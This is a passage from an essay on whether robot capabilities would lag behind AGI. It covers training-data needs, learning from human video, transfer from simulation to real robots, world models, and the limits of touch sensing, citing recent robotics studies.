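So a few practice episodes are sometimes enough, as the argument predicts, but they were far from enough for housework. In 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. People have loaded a dishwasher by controlling a real humanoid, though not the same robot as the simulated one, so the failure probably has more to do with control than with humanoid bodies. None of these language models can yet do all remote work, so Binder's argument doesn't require them to succeed. But they can do a great deal of it, and they are still much worse at operating robots.

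In one experiment, a language model outperformed people at operating a robot. In August 2025, Anthropic asked teams of its staff, none of them robotics experts, to get an off-the-shelf robot dog to do a series of tasks. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, later did all the tasks the teams had completed, and was about 20 times faster than the quickest team. However, much of the difficulty was in computer work. The team without AI help got stuck connecting to the robot, as did Claude Opus 4.1 when it tried the tasks alone.

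Cost is a separate obstacle, because AGI has to do remote work at a competitive price. Playground found that the top language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark with real robots, at about 30 minutes and $115 for each task it completes. If progress continued at its pace since September, the top model would finish about nine in ten within a year, at three minutes and $12 each. At the average pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster projection is based on less than three months of results, and most of the recent improvement came from two models released eight days apart.

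## How much training data robots need and how fast it can be collected

The fast policy that carries out a robot's movements learns mostly from examples, and Physical Intelligence says a shortage of them is most of the reason robots lag behind office AI. How long the shortage would last after AGI depends on how many examples a robot needs and how quickly people and machines could record them.

### Learning by imitation

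Most robot policies learn by imitation. A person performs a task many times, usually by teleoperating the robot, while a computer records what the robot's sensors measured and how its motors moved. Training then adjusts the policy until it responds to the same sensor readings with roughly the same movements as the person.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, a paper on Physical Intelligence's robot model of that name, describe training as a search for the settings θ that maximise

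E<sub>D</sub>[log π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t:t+H</sub> | o<sub>t−T:t</sub>, C<sub>t</sub>)]

Here o stands for recent camera images and joint positions, C for context such as the instruction "clean up the kitchen", and a for the next H movement commands. π is the probability the policy gives those commands, and E is the average over the recordings D. Training therefore makes the recorded movements as likely as possible, given what the robot could sense at the time. π0.7 predicts 50 commands at once, which is one second of movement on most of its robots, and carries out 15 or 25 of them before predicting again.

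The formula requires both observations (o) and actions (a), and ordinary video supplies only part of o. A video of someone folding a towel doesn't record how far each joint turned or how hard the fingers pressed. Language models don't have this problem because text already contains the next word, which is what they are trained to predict.

### A gap of 100,000 years

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the warehouse robot company Ambi Robotics. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large AI model, a figure he credits to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. If a model learns from 11 trillion words, for example, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break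 would need more than 80,000 years to read them, before looking at any images.

The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings and took many people and robots most of a year to make. At that rate, collecting as much data as language models are trained on would take 100,000 years.

A million people recording for eight hours a day could collect 100,000 years of data, or about 876 million hours, in about 110 days. At $15 an hour, their wages would come to about $13 billion, not including equipment. If each of them controlled a $20,000 robot, like 1X's NEO, the robots would add $20 billion and take years to manufacture. They could start much sooner if they recorded their own hands instead.

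Forethought expects AI to direct human manual workers in the first phase after AGI. If ten million of those workers wore cameras on the job, they would record 876 million hours in 11 working days, and they might not need separate wages for recording.

So the number of hours alone is not much of an obstacle for a rich company or a government. But the calculation assumes that every hour is equally useful, that a recording captures everything a robot has to learn, and that robots need as much data as language models do.

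### Variety and quality

A large dataset is of limited use if it lacks variety. If a million people spent 110 days folding the same towel, the resulting 876 million hours of data would teach a robot only to fold that towel. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which robots handled new situations better when they had trained with a wider variety of objects and places, while repeated demonstrations soon stopped helping.

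Ai and colleagues tested whether the variety of training data matters by training one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the one without the most varied recordings did much worse on short tasks it had not practised.

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on recordings from a single source with models trained on a similar amount from several sources. The single-source models made errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large when predicting where a robot's wrist should go. Yuan and colleagues caution that the models also learned from different robot data, so the variety of sources does not explain the whole gap.

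Workers with cameras collect more varied data than a hall full of paid collectors, because bakeries, repair shops and building sites already contain the awkward objects and unusual situations that a collection company would have to stage.

Labeling recordings by quality can make even the worse ones useful for training. Robotics teams have often thrown away their worse recordings because a policy that imitates clumsy people may become clumsy. Ai and colleagues sorted recordings of laundry folding by speed and neatness, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of them, and on the full set. With the usual kind of training, adding the worse recordings could make the model worse. When each recording was labeled for speed, quality and mistakes, the model kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality fell. The researchers could then ask it for fast work of the highest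 quality with no mistakes. People wrote the quality labels, but AGI could judge the videos instead.

### Learning from people's hands

Goldberg rejects internet video as a source. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, stacking cups or folding laundry. But the videos are two-dimensional, and robots need data on precise three-dimensional movements. He doesn't expect computer vision to recover the exact motion of fingers and objects from them in the foreseeable future.

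Researchers have since made progress with a different kind of video, filmed by cameras that people wear on their heads. These cameras capture the hands from roughly where a humanoid's camera would be. Software estimates the position of the wrist and fingers in each frame and converts it into joint angles for a robot hand. The estimates are still inexact, but researchers hope a robot can learn from a large number of rough examples.

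Zheng and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, trained models on up to 20,854 hours of such video. They then gave each model at most 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each of five tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The average task completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. This suggests that a robot can learn a lot from human video even though, as Goldberg said, the exact movements are hard to recover.

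They also fitted the formula L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D, where L is the models' error in predicting people's hand movements and D is the amount of video. Each doubling of the video cuts the error by about 0.002. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, so the formula makes sense only if D is in thousands of hours. Even then, the error reaches zero at about three million hours. The trend must therefore flatten well before 876 million hours, and the formula can't predict what a robot would learn from that much video.

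Robots that learn from human video still need some robot data. Zheng and colleagues could teach a robot a new task from a single robot demonstration only after training it on a small set of matched recordings, about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks in front of identically placed cameras. Models without that step failed. With it, the robot folded a shirt 88% of the time after learning from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that the robot's hand moves much like a person's. Human data may be less useful for a robot with a two-fingered gripper, although Zheng and colleagues also found large gains with a three-fingered hand.

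Human video also helped in other experiments, but by different amounts. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from nothing to 7,831 hours in four steps. Success on four real tasks rose at every step. Yuan and colleagues found much smaller gains when they increased the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. One model's success in a simulated kitchen rose from 38% to 44% and another's from 40% to 45%. Each figure comes from 240 attempts, so differences that small could be luck. The two results with larger amounts of human video are more encouraging, and the benefits may appear only after the first few thousand hours.

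Yuan and colleagues also found that with more human video, their models got better at predicting where the robot's wrist should go, but not consistently better at turning the wrist or placing the fingers. This is more worrying for dexterity, because getting the wrist to the right place isn't enough. When Zheng and colleagues trained a model only on people's wrist movements, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Yuan and colleagues suspect that human and robot hands differ too much, and that the software inaccurately estimates where people's fingers are.

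Video also leaves out touch. Someone pushing a plug into a socket feels it catch, but a viewer may see nothing change. Researchers can record touch by putting sensors on people. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus's team at MIT measures fingertip pressure as well as movement while volunteers chop vegetables and pour liquids. *Ego2Real* (2026) teaches robots two-handed tasks from human demonstrations that include touch. If touch proves essential, though, nobody can add it to the hundreds of thousands of hours of video that companies already have. Collecting it from ten million workers would require sensor gloves they could tolerate all day, which would be harder to arrange than giving them cameras.

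NVIDIA has gone furthest in training robots on human video. Its GR00T 2 model, announced in November 2026, learned from about 403,000 hours of it, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026). The training data also included 10,000 hours of people working with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. GR00T 2 predicts what the camera will see next as well as what the robot should do, so it can learn what happens when a part meets a slot even from video with no record of the actions. In a controlled test, adding human video raised average progress on 72 real tasks from 50% to 70%.

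In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) reports for NVIDIA that GR00T 2 succeeded 71% of the time on 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. Five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time. NVIDIA ran these tests itself, and 易 warns that the model is still far from working steadily in a complicated factory.

The proportions in GR00T 2's training data follow a common pattern. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which presents a collection of first-person video of skilled work, describes a pyramid with web data and human video at the base, synthetic data in the middle and real robot data at the top. Adding more web data and human video is cheap. Real robot data has to be collected on robots, but so far only a small fraction of the total training hours has needed to be of this kind.

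### How far the existing data have taken robots

In November 2025, less than three months after Goldberg's editorial, the startup Generalist declared that robotics was no longer limited by data. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* introduced a model trained on 270,000 hours of data, or about 31 years. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, collecting 876 million hours would take about 1,700 years, which is still far too long but much less than 100,000 years. Most of the difference comes from recording the data with people instead of robots, who wore low-cost devices as they worked in homes, warehouses and factories.

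Generalist also fitted a formula for how much the data help:

L(D) = (D<sub>c</sub> / D)<sup>α</sup>

D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the model's general training, or pretraining. L is the model's error in predicting the next movement on a particular job, such as sorting and hanging clothes, after a fixed amount of further training on that job. D<sub>c</sub> and α are constants fitted to the results. The smaller α is, the more pretraining data it takes to reduce the error. Halving the error would take four times as much data if α were 0.5 and about a thousand times as much if it were 0.1.

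The error measures how closely the model's movements match a person's, not whether the job gets done. A robot could copy a person almost perfectly and still drop the shirt, or fold it well in a way nobody showed it. In tests on real robots, however, models with more pretraining also succeeded more often. The best ones also had more than 550 hours of practice data for the job. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving as training went on, while those with seven billion continued to improve.

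GEN-1 followed in April 2026, pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of data, none of it from robots. Generalist tested it on servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. It succeeded 99% of the time, compared with an average of 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model with no pretraining. Each task required about one hour of robot data after pretraining. GEN-1 also folded a box in 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as GEN-0.

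More computing power, better algorithms and the robots' own practice also contributed to GEN-1's results. Generalist calls the tasks simple and says GEN-1 falls short of 99% on some others it has tried. Even 99% can be too low for paid work. But the comparison with no pretraining is strong evidence that recordings of people can replace most of the robot data for tasks like these.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports how well a robot model performed new tasks after a single demonstration. The researchers put a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds into the model's 30-second memory, with no further training. The model succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, such as opening a jar, working a zip and taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of demonstrations per task and ten training steps, each a small adjustment of the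 model's settings, it succeeded 83% of the time. All ten tasks were short, and skills learned from one demonstration broke down more easily than those learned through training.

If results like these extend to harder work, teaching a robot each new task would take very little data. A million tasks at five minutes each would need about 83,000 hours of demonstrations, less than a third of what GEN-0 was trained on. Almost all data collection would be for pretraining, which a company has to do only once.

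| Training data | Date | Hours | Equivalent in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset known to Goldberg | August 2025 | about 9,000 | 1 |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | over 500,000 | over 57 |
| GR00T 2 | November 2026 | about 436,500 | 50 |
| A large language model, by Goldberg's estimate | 2025 | 876 million | 100,000 |

GEN-1 mastered its tasks with less than a thousandth of the data in Goldberg's estimate, which is some reason to think robots need less data than language models. Much of a language model's training data is about subjects like law, history and chemistry, and a robot can get that knowledge from a language model instead of from recordings of movement. But packing a phone is much easier than repairing a boiler, and nobody has measured how much data boiler repair would take. The data gap may be a hundred times smaller than Goldberg's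 estimate for most work but still very large for some.

### Moving skills to another robot

Training data would go further if robots could learn from recordings made with other robots. Ai and colleagues tested this with shirt folding. Physical Intelligence had recorded the task mostly on small, light arms and never on a pair of UR5e arms, heavy industrial machines that its staff found hard to control. The company's model, π0.7, folded shirts with the UR5e arms 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice operating robots but had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

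π0.7 didn't simply repeat the old movements. On the small robot, people had approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, but on the UR5e π0.7 reached straight down, which suits the larger arms better. The result supports the premise of the teleoperation argument that an AI could take to an unfamiliar machine about as well as a person. It supports it only for first attempts, and π0.7 had seen the UR5e arms do other jobs.

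Physical Intelligence's model is less dependable when a task is new. It often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, compared with 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. The dataset is so large that it is also hard to tell which tasks are unfamiliar. *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, describes how staff tried to find out where the model had learned to use an air fryer. They found two recordings of a robot closing one, along with some data from outside the company. The robot did only part of the job when simply asked to cook a sweet potato, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step.

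By the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind had a model small enough to run on board a robot that could adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data (Google DeepMind, 2026). In October, Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers adapt its models. Developers upload recordings from their own robots, train a model on the company's computers, and run it over the internet (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). When the robot fails, they record more data on whatever it got wrong and train again. After four days of this, the startup Almond had a robot smoothing the edges of parts for its own assembly. Other users are trying the models in kitchens, and one has a wheel loader filling trucks at a commercial site.

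The programme shows how AGI might speed up robot development before anyone has built a fully general robot. A developer has to decide which failures matter, plan the next recordings, start the training and read the results, all of which is computer work. The recordings and tests are still limited by the robot's speed.

### Whether data will be enough

At a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six researchers debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation", with Goldberg as moderator. Science Robotics published a summary that August.

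Rus and her MIT colleague Russ Tedrake argued for relying on data. Rus said that the physics in engineers' models works in controlled settings but fails outside them, and that no model built from first principles captures a task like folding laundry. Tedrake described a robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As its training data grew, it began to recover from its own mistakes, which programmers previously had to teach it by hand. They also pointed out that people built ships and engines long before understanding the science behind them.

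Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued that, in addition to data, robots need engineered models, meaning explicit mathematics of motion, force and contact. Kaelbling worried that systems without them may work "until they suddenly don't". Billard thought that robotics would not repeat the success of language models, because real-world data are scarce and physical tasks vary without limit. Park argued that physics can show researchers which data to collect. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted to combine engineered models with learning from data, and cited robots that learned only from raw data and struggled with unusual cases that a physical model could have anticipated.

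Later evidence has weakened Billard's point about scarcity the most. Within 15 months of the debate, companies had datasets dozens of times larger than any Goldberg had known of, and success rates had risen along with them. This kind of evidence does less to address Kaelbling's worry, because a few hundred attempts reveal little about rare failures. Tedrake himself thought robotics would probably need both data and models and might take decades.

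The length of the capability lag may not depend much on whether data are enough or engineered models are needed. Engineered models are slow to build because experts are scarce, but the work is mostly mathematics and programming, which AGI could do. If data are enough, the delay is the time it takes to collect them. The lag would be longest if robots need some kind of data that people can't easily record, such as touch, and nobody can write down the physics either.

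### Robots that collect data as they work

Goldberg agrees with those who expect data-driven methods to prevail eventually, and he proposes a way to get the data sooner. Thousands of industrial robots already work around the clock, but companies save few of the recordings, and most of the robots repeat one movement all day. He suggests using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings don't, such as sorting parcels. The data these robots recorded as they worked would then help them learn similar jobs.

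Waymo and Ambi already collect data from robots doing paid work. Waymo's driverless taxis collect it on every trip, and people can guide them remotely when something unfamiliar happens. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years' worth of data in four years, which helped the company develop a machine that stacks packages. Goldberg has a stake in Ambi's success, but customers pay for the sorting, so collecting the data costs Ambi almost nothing.

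Physical Intelligence has found that a robot's own work makes good training data. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on recordings of earlier models doing tasks by themselves, including their failures. A version trained without those recordings was worse at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, with the biggest drop in how much it got done in an hour.

The drawback is that this data lacks variety. Ambi's 22 years come to about 193,000 hours, over two thirds as much as GEN-0 learned from, but a robot won't learn to crack an egg by handling parcels, however many it handles. Robots can collect varied data only if they do varied work, and customers won't buy them for varied work until they can do it. Goldberg proposes expanding one job at a time, which could be slow if each new job needs its own engineering. AGI would shorten each step by making that engineering cheap.

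The number of robots also limits how fast data can be collected. If all 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 worked 20 hours a day, they would need seven and a half years to record 876 million hours. A million robots would need 44 days. If recordings of people turn out to be a poor substitute for data from robots, the capability lag will depend partly on the production lag, because the robots have to be built before they can collect data.

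## Simulation and why its results fail to carry over to real handling

Simulated robots can practise without first being manufactured, and breaking one costs nothing. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) gave a simulated hand about two years of practice every hour. Walking and flying skills learned in simulation usually work on real robots. Results for handling objects are mixed, and they tend to get worse the more a task depends on the exact contact between the fingers and the object.

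### Trial and error in a simulator

A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it move. It takes their positions and speeds and the robot's latest command, works out where everything will be a few thousandths of a second later, and repeats the calculation from there.

Policies trained in a simulator usually learn by reinforcement learning, which uses a score instead of a person's example. The policy starts with roughly random commands, and a formula called the reward scores what happens. To train a robot hand to turn a block to a requested position, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave points for rotation towards the target, added 5 for reaching it and took off 20 for dropping the block. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm makes the commands that led to high scores more likely. Thousands of simulated copies of the robot can practise at the same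 time.

The trouble is that a policy learns the simulator's mistakes along with its physics. Some simulators let solid objects sink slightly into each other, for example, and a policy may discover a grip that works only because of this. The sim-to-real gap is the performance that a policy loses when it moves to a real robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write it as

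|J<sub>sim</sub>(π) − J<sub>real</sub>(π)|

where J is the total reward that policy π can expect. They distinguish this from the difference between the simulated world and the real one. A simulator can be wrong about many things without harming a policy that doesn't depend on them.

Randomised training produces policies of this kind. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, taught a simulated arm to push a puck to a target. They varied 95 properties of the simulated world at random, including the masses of the arm's parts, the puck's friction, the height of the table and the delay between commands. Training then looked for the policy that maximises

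E<sub>μ∼ρ</sub> [ E<sub>τ∼p(τ|π,μ)</sub> [ Σ<sub>t</sub> r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) ] ]

μ is one set of values for the 95 properties, and ρ is the distribution it comes from. τ is one attempt in the world that μ describes, and r is the reward for taking action a in situation s at time t. The inner average covers all the attempts the policy might make in one world, and the outer average covers all the worlds. A policy that does well across thousands of simulated worlds is more likely to work in the real one.

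The policy is not given the friction coefficient μ, but it has a memory, so it can estimate how slippery the puck is from how far the last push moved it. On the real arm, the policy pushed the puck about as well as it had in simulation.

### Why a glass is harder than a floor

Suppose a robot holds a 0.3 kg glass between two fingers. Gravity pulls the glass down with a force of about 2.9 newtons. The friction at each finger can hold up at most the squeezing force N multiplied by the friction coefficient c, so the robot keeps its grip only if

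2cN ≥ 2.9, or N ≥ 2.9 / 2c

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with about 2.9 newtons to hold the glass. If the coefficient is 0.3, perhaps because the glass is wet, each has to press with about 4.9. A policy that learned to press with 2.9 newtons in a simulator set to 0.5 will drop the wet glass, because friction supports only about 1.8 newtons of its weight. The glass slips two centimetres in a tenth of a second.

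Randomised training solves this version of the problem. If the friction coefficient varies between 0.3 and 0.5 during training, the policy learns to press with at least 4.9 newtons, which a sturdy glass can withstand. But a full paper cup of the same weight might buckle at 4 newtons, so no single grip force would work across the whole range. The robot would have to find out how slippery the cup is and perhaps support it from below.

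Real contact also involves much more than a single coefficient. The force on a fingertip is zero until it touches the glass, then jumps almost at once, so a tiny error in position can determine whether there is any force at all. Goldberg says that an error of less than a millimetre can make the difference between carrying a glass of water and dropping it. Peng and colleagues note that friction can vary a lot across the surface of one object. Soft materials such as cloth or a rubber fingertip change shape under pressure, so the simulator must track many points on them instead of one position. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators save computing time by treating contact as a few points or springs, which can cause unstable grasps that would never occur in reality.

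Walking transfers from simulation to real robots better than handling does, and contact alone can't explain the difference because feet make contact too. A walking robot mostly needs an accurate model of its own body, which engineers can measure once, and of the ground, which is usually hard and stays still. If one step lands slightly wrong, the next can correct it. A robot that handles objects constantly meets new ones, and it can't undo a mistake like dropping a glass. A drone in flight touches only air, and drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions at racing.

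Walking carries over from simulation more easily than handling does, but soft ground reduces that advantage. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid trained only in simulation could squat on a soft mattress, a surface it had never encountered, but it would have needed special training to walk there steadily.

### OpenAI's robot hand

The best-known attempt to transfer handling skills from simulation to a real robot is Dactyl, which Andrychowicz and colleagues built at OpenAI. Its five-fingered hand had to turn a block in its palm to a series of requested positions. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one turn, or completed 50 turns.

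In simulation, the median was 50 turns, the maximum possible. On the real hand, the median was 13, and individual trials ranged from 1 to 50. These results came from randomised training, which varied friction by up to 30% and masses by up to 50%. Without any randomisation, the median on the real hand was zero. It was 2 when training left out only the varied physics, and also 2 when training left out only the added delays and other effects that the simulator normally ignores.

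With randomisation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated practice, compared with 3 years in a single unvarying world, although on OpenAI's computers this took only 50 hours instead of an hour and a half. The policy also needed a memory, and a version without one managed a median of 3.5 turns. After five seconds of handling a simulated block, the contents of the memory were enough to tell in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average, so the memory was storing information about the simulated world during handling.

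Some of Dactyl's failures came from things missing from the simulator. The edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole in the real hand, and varying the friction in simulation can't prepare a policy for a hole that isn't simulated. The simulated fingertips were rigid. The team ignored the real hand's touch sensors because their readings also changed with temperature and air pressure and were too hard to simulate. When the team tried a ball instead of a block, the hand managed only a few turns in a row.

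A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, first sent the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one, compared how the joints moved, and adjusted the simulation until the two agreed more closely. Training started in a single simulated world with the calibrated values. Whenever the policy did well enough, the software widened the range of one property, so the worlds became more varied as the policy improved. The hand learned to solve the cube after about 13,000 years of simulated practice, which took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines.

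### Humanoids that learned to move in simulation

Researchers have since greatly narrowed the gap for whole-body movement. *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid trained only in simulation to climb over obstacles between about 35 centimetres and a metre high, using its own depth camera. In simulation, it crossed single obstacles at least 98% of the time and completed 96% of courses with three obstacles. The real robot crossed single obstacles in 29 of 30 attempts and completed four of five courses. It also succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts at heights slightly outside its training range.

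Five courses are too few to measure the gap precisely, but it is clearly much smaller than Dactyl's. The robot put its hands and knees on the obstacles to climb them, so the result isn't limited to foot contact. Like a floor, though, the obstacles were hard and didn't move.

*Humanoid-GPT* (Qi, Chen et al., 2026) trained a policy in simulation to copy human movement, using two billion frames of recorded motion. A real G1 robot could then perform dances and kung fu moves that were not in the recordings. However, the training data excluded recordings in which people interacted with objects, such as sitting on a chair or climbing stairs, because the simulated robot had only a bare floor to stand on. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well the approach would work in a furnished room.

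Even when the robot handles no objects, the transfer from simulation isn't perfect. *Learning Asynchronous Upper-body Task-space Trajectory Tracking Policy for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the robot fell or otherwise failed in ten of 70 real-world trials of walking, kneeling, standing up and similar motions.

### Robots that learned to handle things in simulation

Goldberg's description of simulation as "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation is now too pessimistic for picking up objects. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* cites RobustDexGrasp, a system that grasped 97.0% of nearly 248,000 simulated objects and 94.6% of 512 real ones. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), policies trained only in simulation picked up objects and put them down elsewhere in four real settings. In 120 trials each, the best of these policies clearly beat a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5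 model trained on a large collection of real demonstrations.

Simulated practice can also beat a small amount of real practice when a robot has to walk as well as handle things. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compares the two on three humanoid tasks. With 100 simulated demonstrations of each task, the real robot succeeded 43.3% of the time, slightly less than the 46.7% it achieved with 100 real ones. With 800 simulated demonstrations, which required no physical work to produce, it succeeded 66.7% of the time. The advantage was larger when the researchers moved the robot's starting point or the table, or changed the objects. In those tests, the robot succeeded 69% of the time after learning from simulated demonstrations and 23% after learning from real ones.

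These successes can depend on details that seem minor in simulation. The humanoid in *FetchMan* (2026), trained without any real data, walked to objects and picked them up 73.3% of the time. When the researchers replaced the part of the policy that interprets camera images with another common one, success in simulation fell from 67% to 42%. On the real robot, the replacement never completed the task. Tests in simulation alone would have shown that the replacement was worse, but not that it would fail every time on the real robot.

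Results are weaker for more dexterous tasks. *Demo2Skill* (2026) trained a policy on 500 simulated examples of each of three tasks. The real robot succeeded in 8 of 11 attempts at picking up and placing an object, 5 of 11 at a two-handed task and 6 of 11 at moving an object within its hand. With so few attempts, the differences between tasks could be luck. A hand trained in simulation to grasp by touch alone did worse, succeeding 27% of the time across 20 real objects, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*.

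A little real practice often makes up for what the simulator gets wrong. Researchers taught a robot hand to spin pens by training it in simulation and then on fewer than 50 real attempts. Others have taught robots to fasten nuts and drive screws by using simulation with simplified objects for the basic movement, then adding real demonstrations that include touch. Most of the practice still happens in the simulator, so the real robots need much less of it.

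### Learned world models

Another approach is to have a neural network, called a world model, learn how the world behaves. It takes recent camera images or sensor readings, along with a movement the robot might make, and predicts what the robot would observe next. If the model is trained on enough examples of cloth being folded, nobody has to write equations for cloth. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 works partly this way.

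A model that learns from video can make predictions that look right but are physically wrong, because video doesn't record how hard fingers press. Errors can also build up when the model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

World models have helped real robots in several ways. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then plan movements for real arms without training on the tasks. DreamGen started with recordings of a humanoid doing one task, picking up and placing an object. It generated videos of the robot doing other things, estimated the movements in them, and used these to teach the real robot 22 new behaviours. Other groups train policies inside a world model, or use one to choose the best version of a policy.

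Models trained without real demonstrations still have modest success rates on real robots. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) tested a model that predicts images and movements together, after training it on about 800 demonstrations per task from an ordinary simulator. The model succeeded 35% of the time on average on a real arm. This was better than simpler policies trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations of each task, but still too unreliable for practical work.

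Inference Magazine expected world models to help more with planning and coarse movements than with fine control, and so far little evidence contradicts this. Speed is one reason they may help less with fine control. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter world model that controls a robot directly, makes seven predictions a second. The wet glass would slip about four centimetres between predictions, so a faster controller would have to tighten the grip.

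Generalist does not think the choice between kinds of model matters much. It calls world models one of robotics' passing fashions and says it combines ideas from them with other ideas. The company has less need to generate data because it has a large stock of real recordings.

### Whether AGI could write a good enough simulator

Simulators are physics-based software, so improving them is remote work, which AGI could do by definition. It could model contact more accurately, make the code faster, and add millions of different kitchens and workshops. This is one of the better reasons to expect a short capability lag, because programming would then make up for some of the missing physical data.

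Today's AI already does some of this work. Eureka used a language model to write reward formulas that outperformed those of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments. Its successor, DrEureka, also set how widely to vary the simulated physics, and matched the choices of human designers on a dexterous task. *Demo2Skill* reconstructs scenes from videos of people and writes them as code. In *SimScale* (2026), AI agents write programs that generate varied simulated objects for robots to practise with.

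But you can't work out how slippery a particular greasy pan is from the equation for friction alone. Someone has to measure it, or measure enough pans to know the likely range. The robot needs measuring too, and Aljalbout and colleagues point out that its behaviour changes as parts wear out, motors warm up and the battery runs down. AGI couldn't make these measurements just by thinking, but it could plan them and have robots carry them out, for example by pushing an object to see how it slides.

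Calibration may require little measurement. Akkaya and colleagues calibrated their simulated hand using recordings of the real one moving freely, and the pen-spinning hand needed fewer than 50 real attempts. When the simulator's equations are wrong, a neural network can learn the difference between what the simulator predicted and what the robot did, and then correct later predictions. This also requires real recordings, but not 100 years of practice on a real robot. Calibration is therefore a reason to expect some delay, but a weak reason to expect a delay of many years.

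Computing power is a second limit. Aljalbout and colleagues consider a perfect simulation computationally infeasible, and more accurate simulations generally take longer to run. Taccel, a simulator that models soft touch sensors in detail, runs 18 times faster than real time across thousands of simulated environments. If that is the combined speed of all the environments, simulating the 100 years of practice that Dactyl needed would take more than five years. A hundred copies of the system could do it in about three weeks. A company running AGI would probably have enough computers for this, though it would have other uses for them. Better software can also reduce the running time. Moving robot simulation onto graphics processors made it 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier methods.

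The simulator also doesn't have to be perfect. Randomised training needs a range of simulated worlds that includes something close enough to reality, and AGI could add effects that people left out, such as the screw holes in Dactyl's hand. It would still have to find out which omissions matter, and the surest way to do that is to run a real robot and see where it fails.

Inference Magazine also argues that a computer can check whether a new algorithm makes an AI better at programming, but only tests on a real robot can show whether it makes the robot better at handling things. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) offers some evidence that simulation can do part of this testing. It compared five ways of controlling a small robot arm on the same 45 arrangements of objects. The five ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality, but all of them scored higher in simulation. AGI could use such a simulator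 to discard bad ideas quickly, but it would need the real arm to learn whether the best one was good enough.

Nobody has shown that simulated rankings are equally trustworthy for moving objects around within a hand. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, none of the main simulation platforms has a direct test of how accurately it models a dexterous hand's contacts. AGI could write such a test, but the test would need real measurements of finger forces to compare with the simulation, and many robot hands have too little touch sensing to provide them.

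## Robot hands, touch and actuators

A robot hand with little sense of touch is hard to simulate accurately and may also be hard to train. Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, argues that today's humanoids will not become dexterous because almost nobody is teaching them to use touch. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual jobs within decades.

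### Brooks's argument from touch

In steps, his 2025 argument runs as follows:

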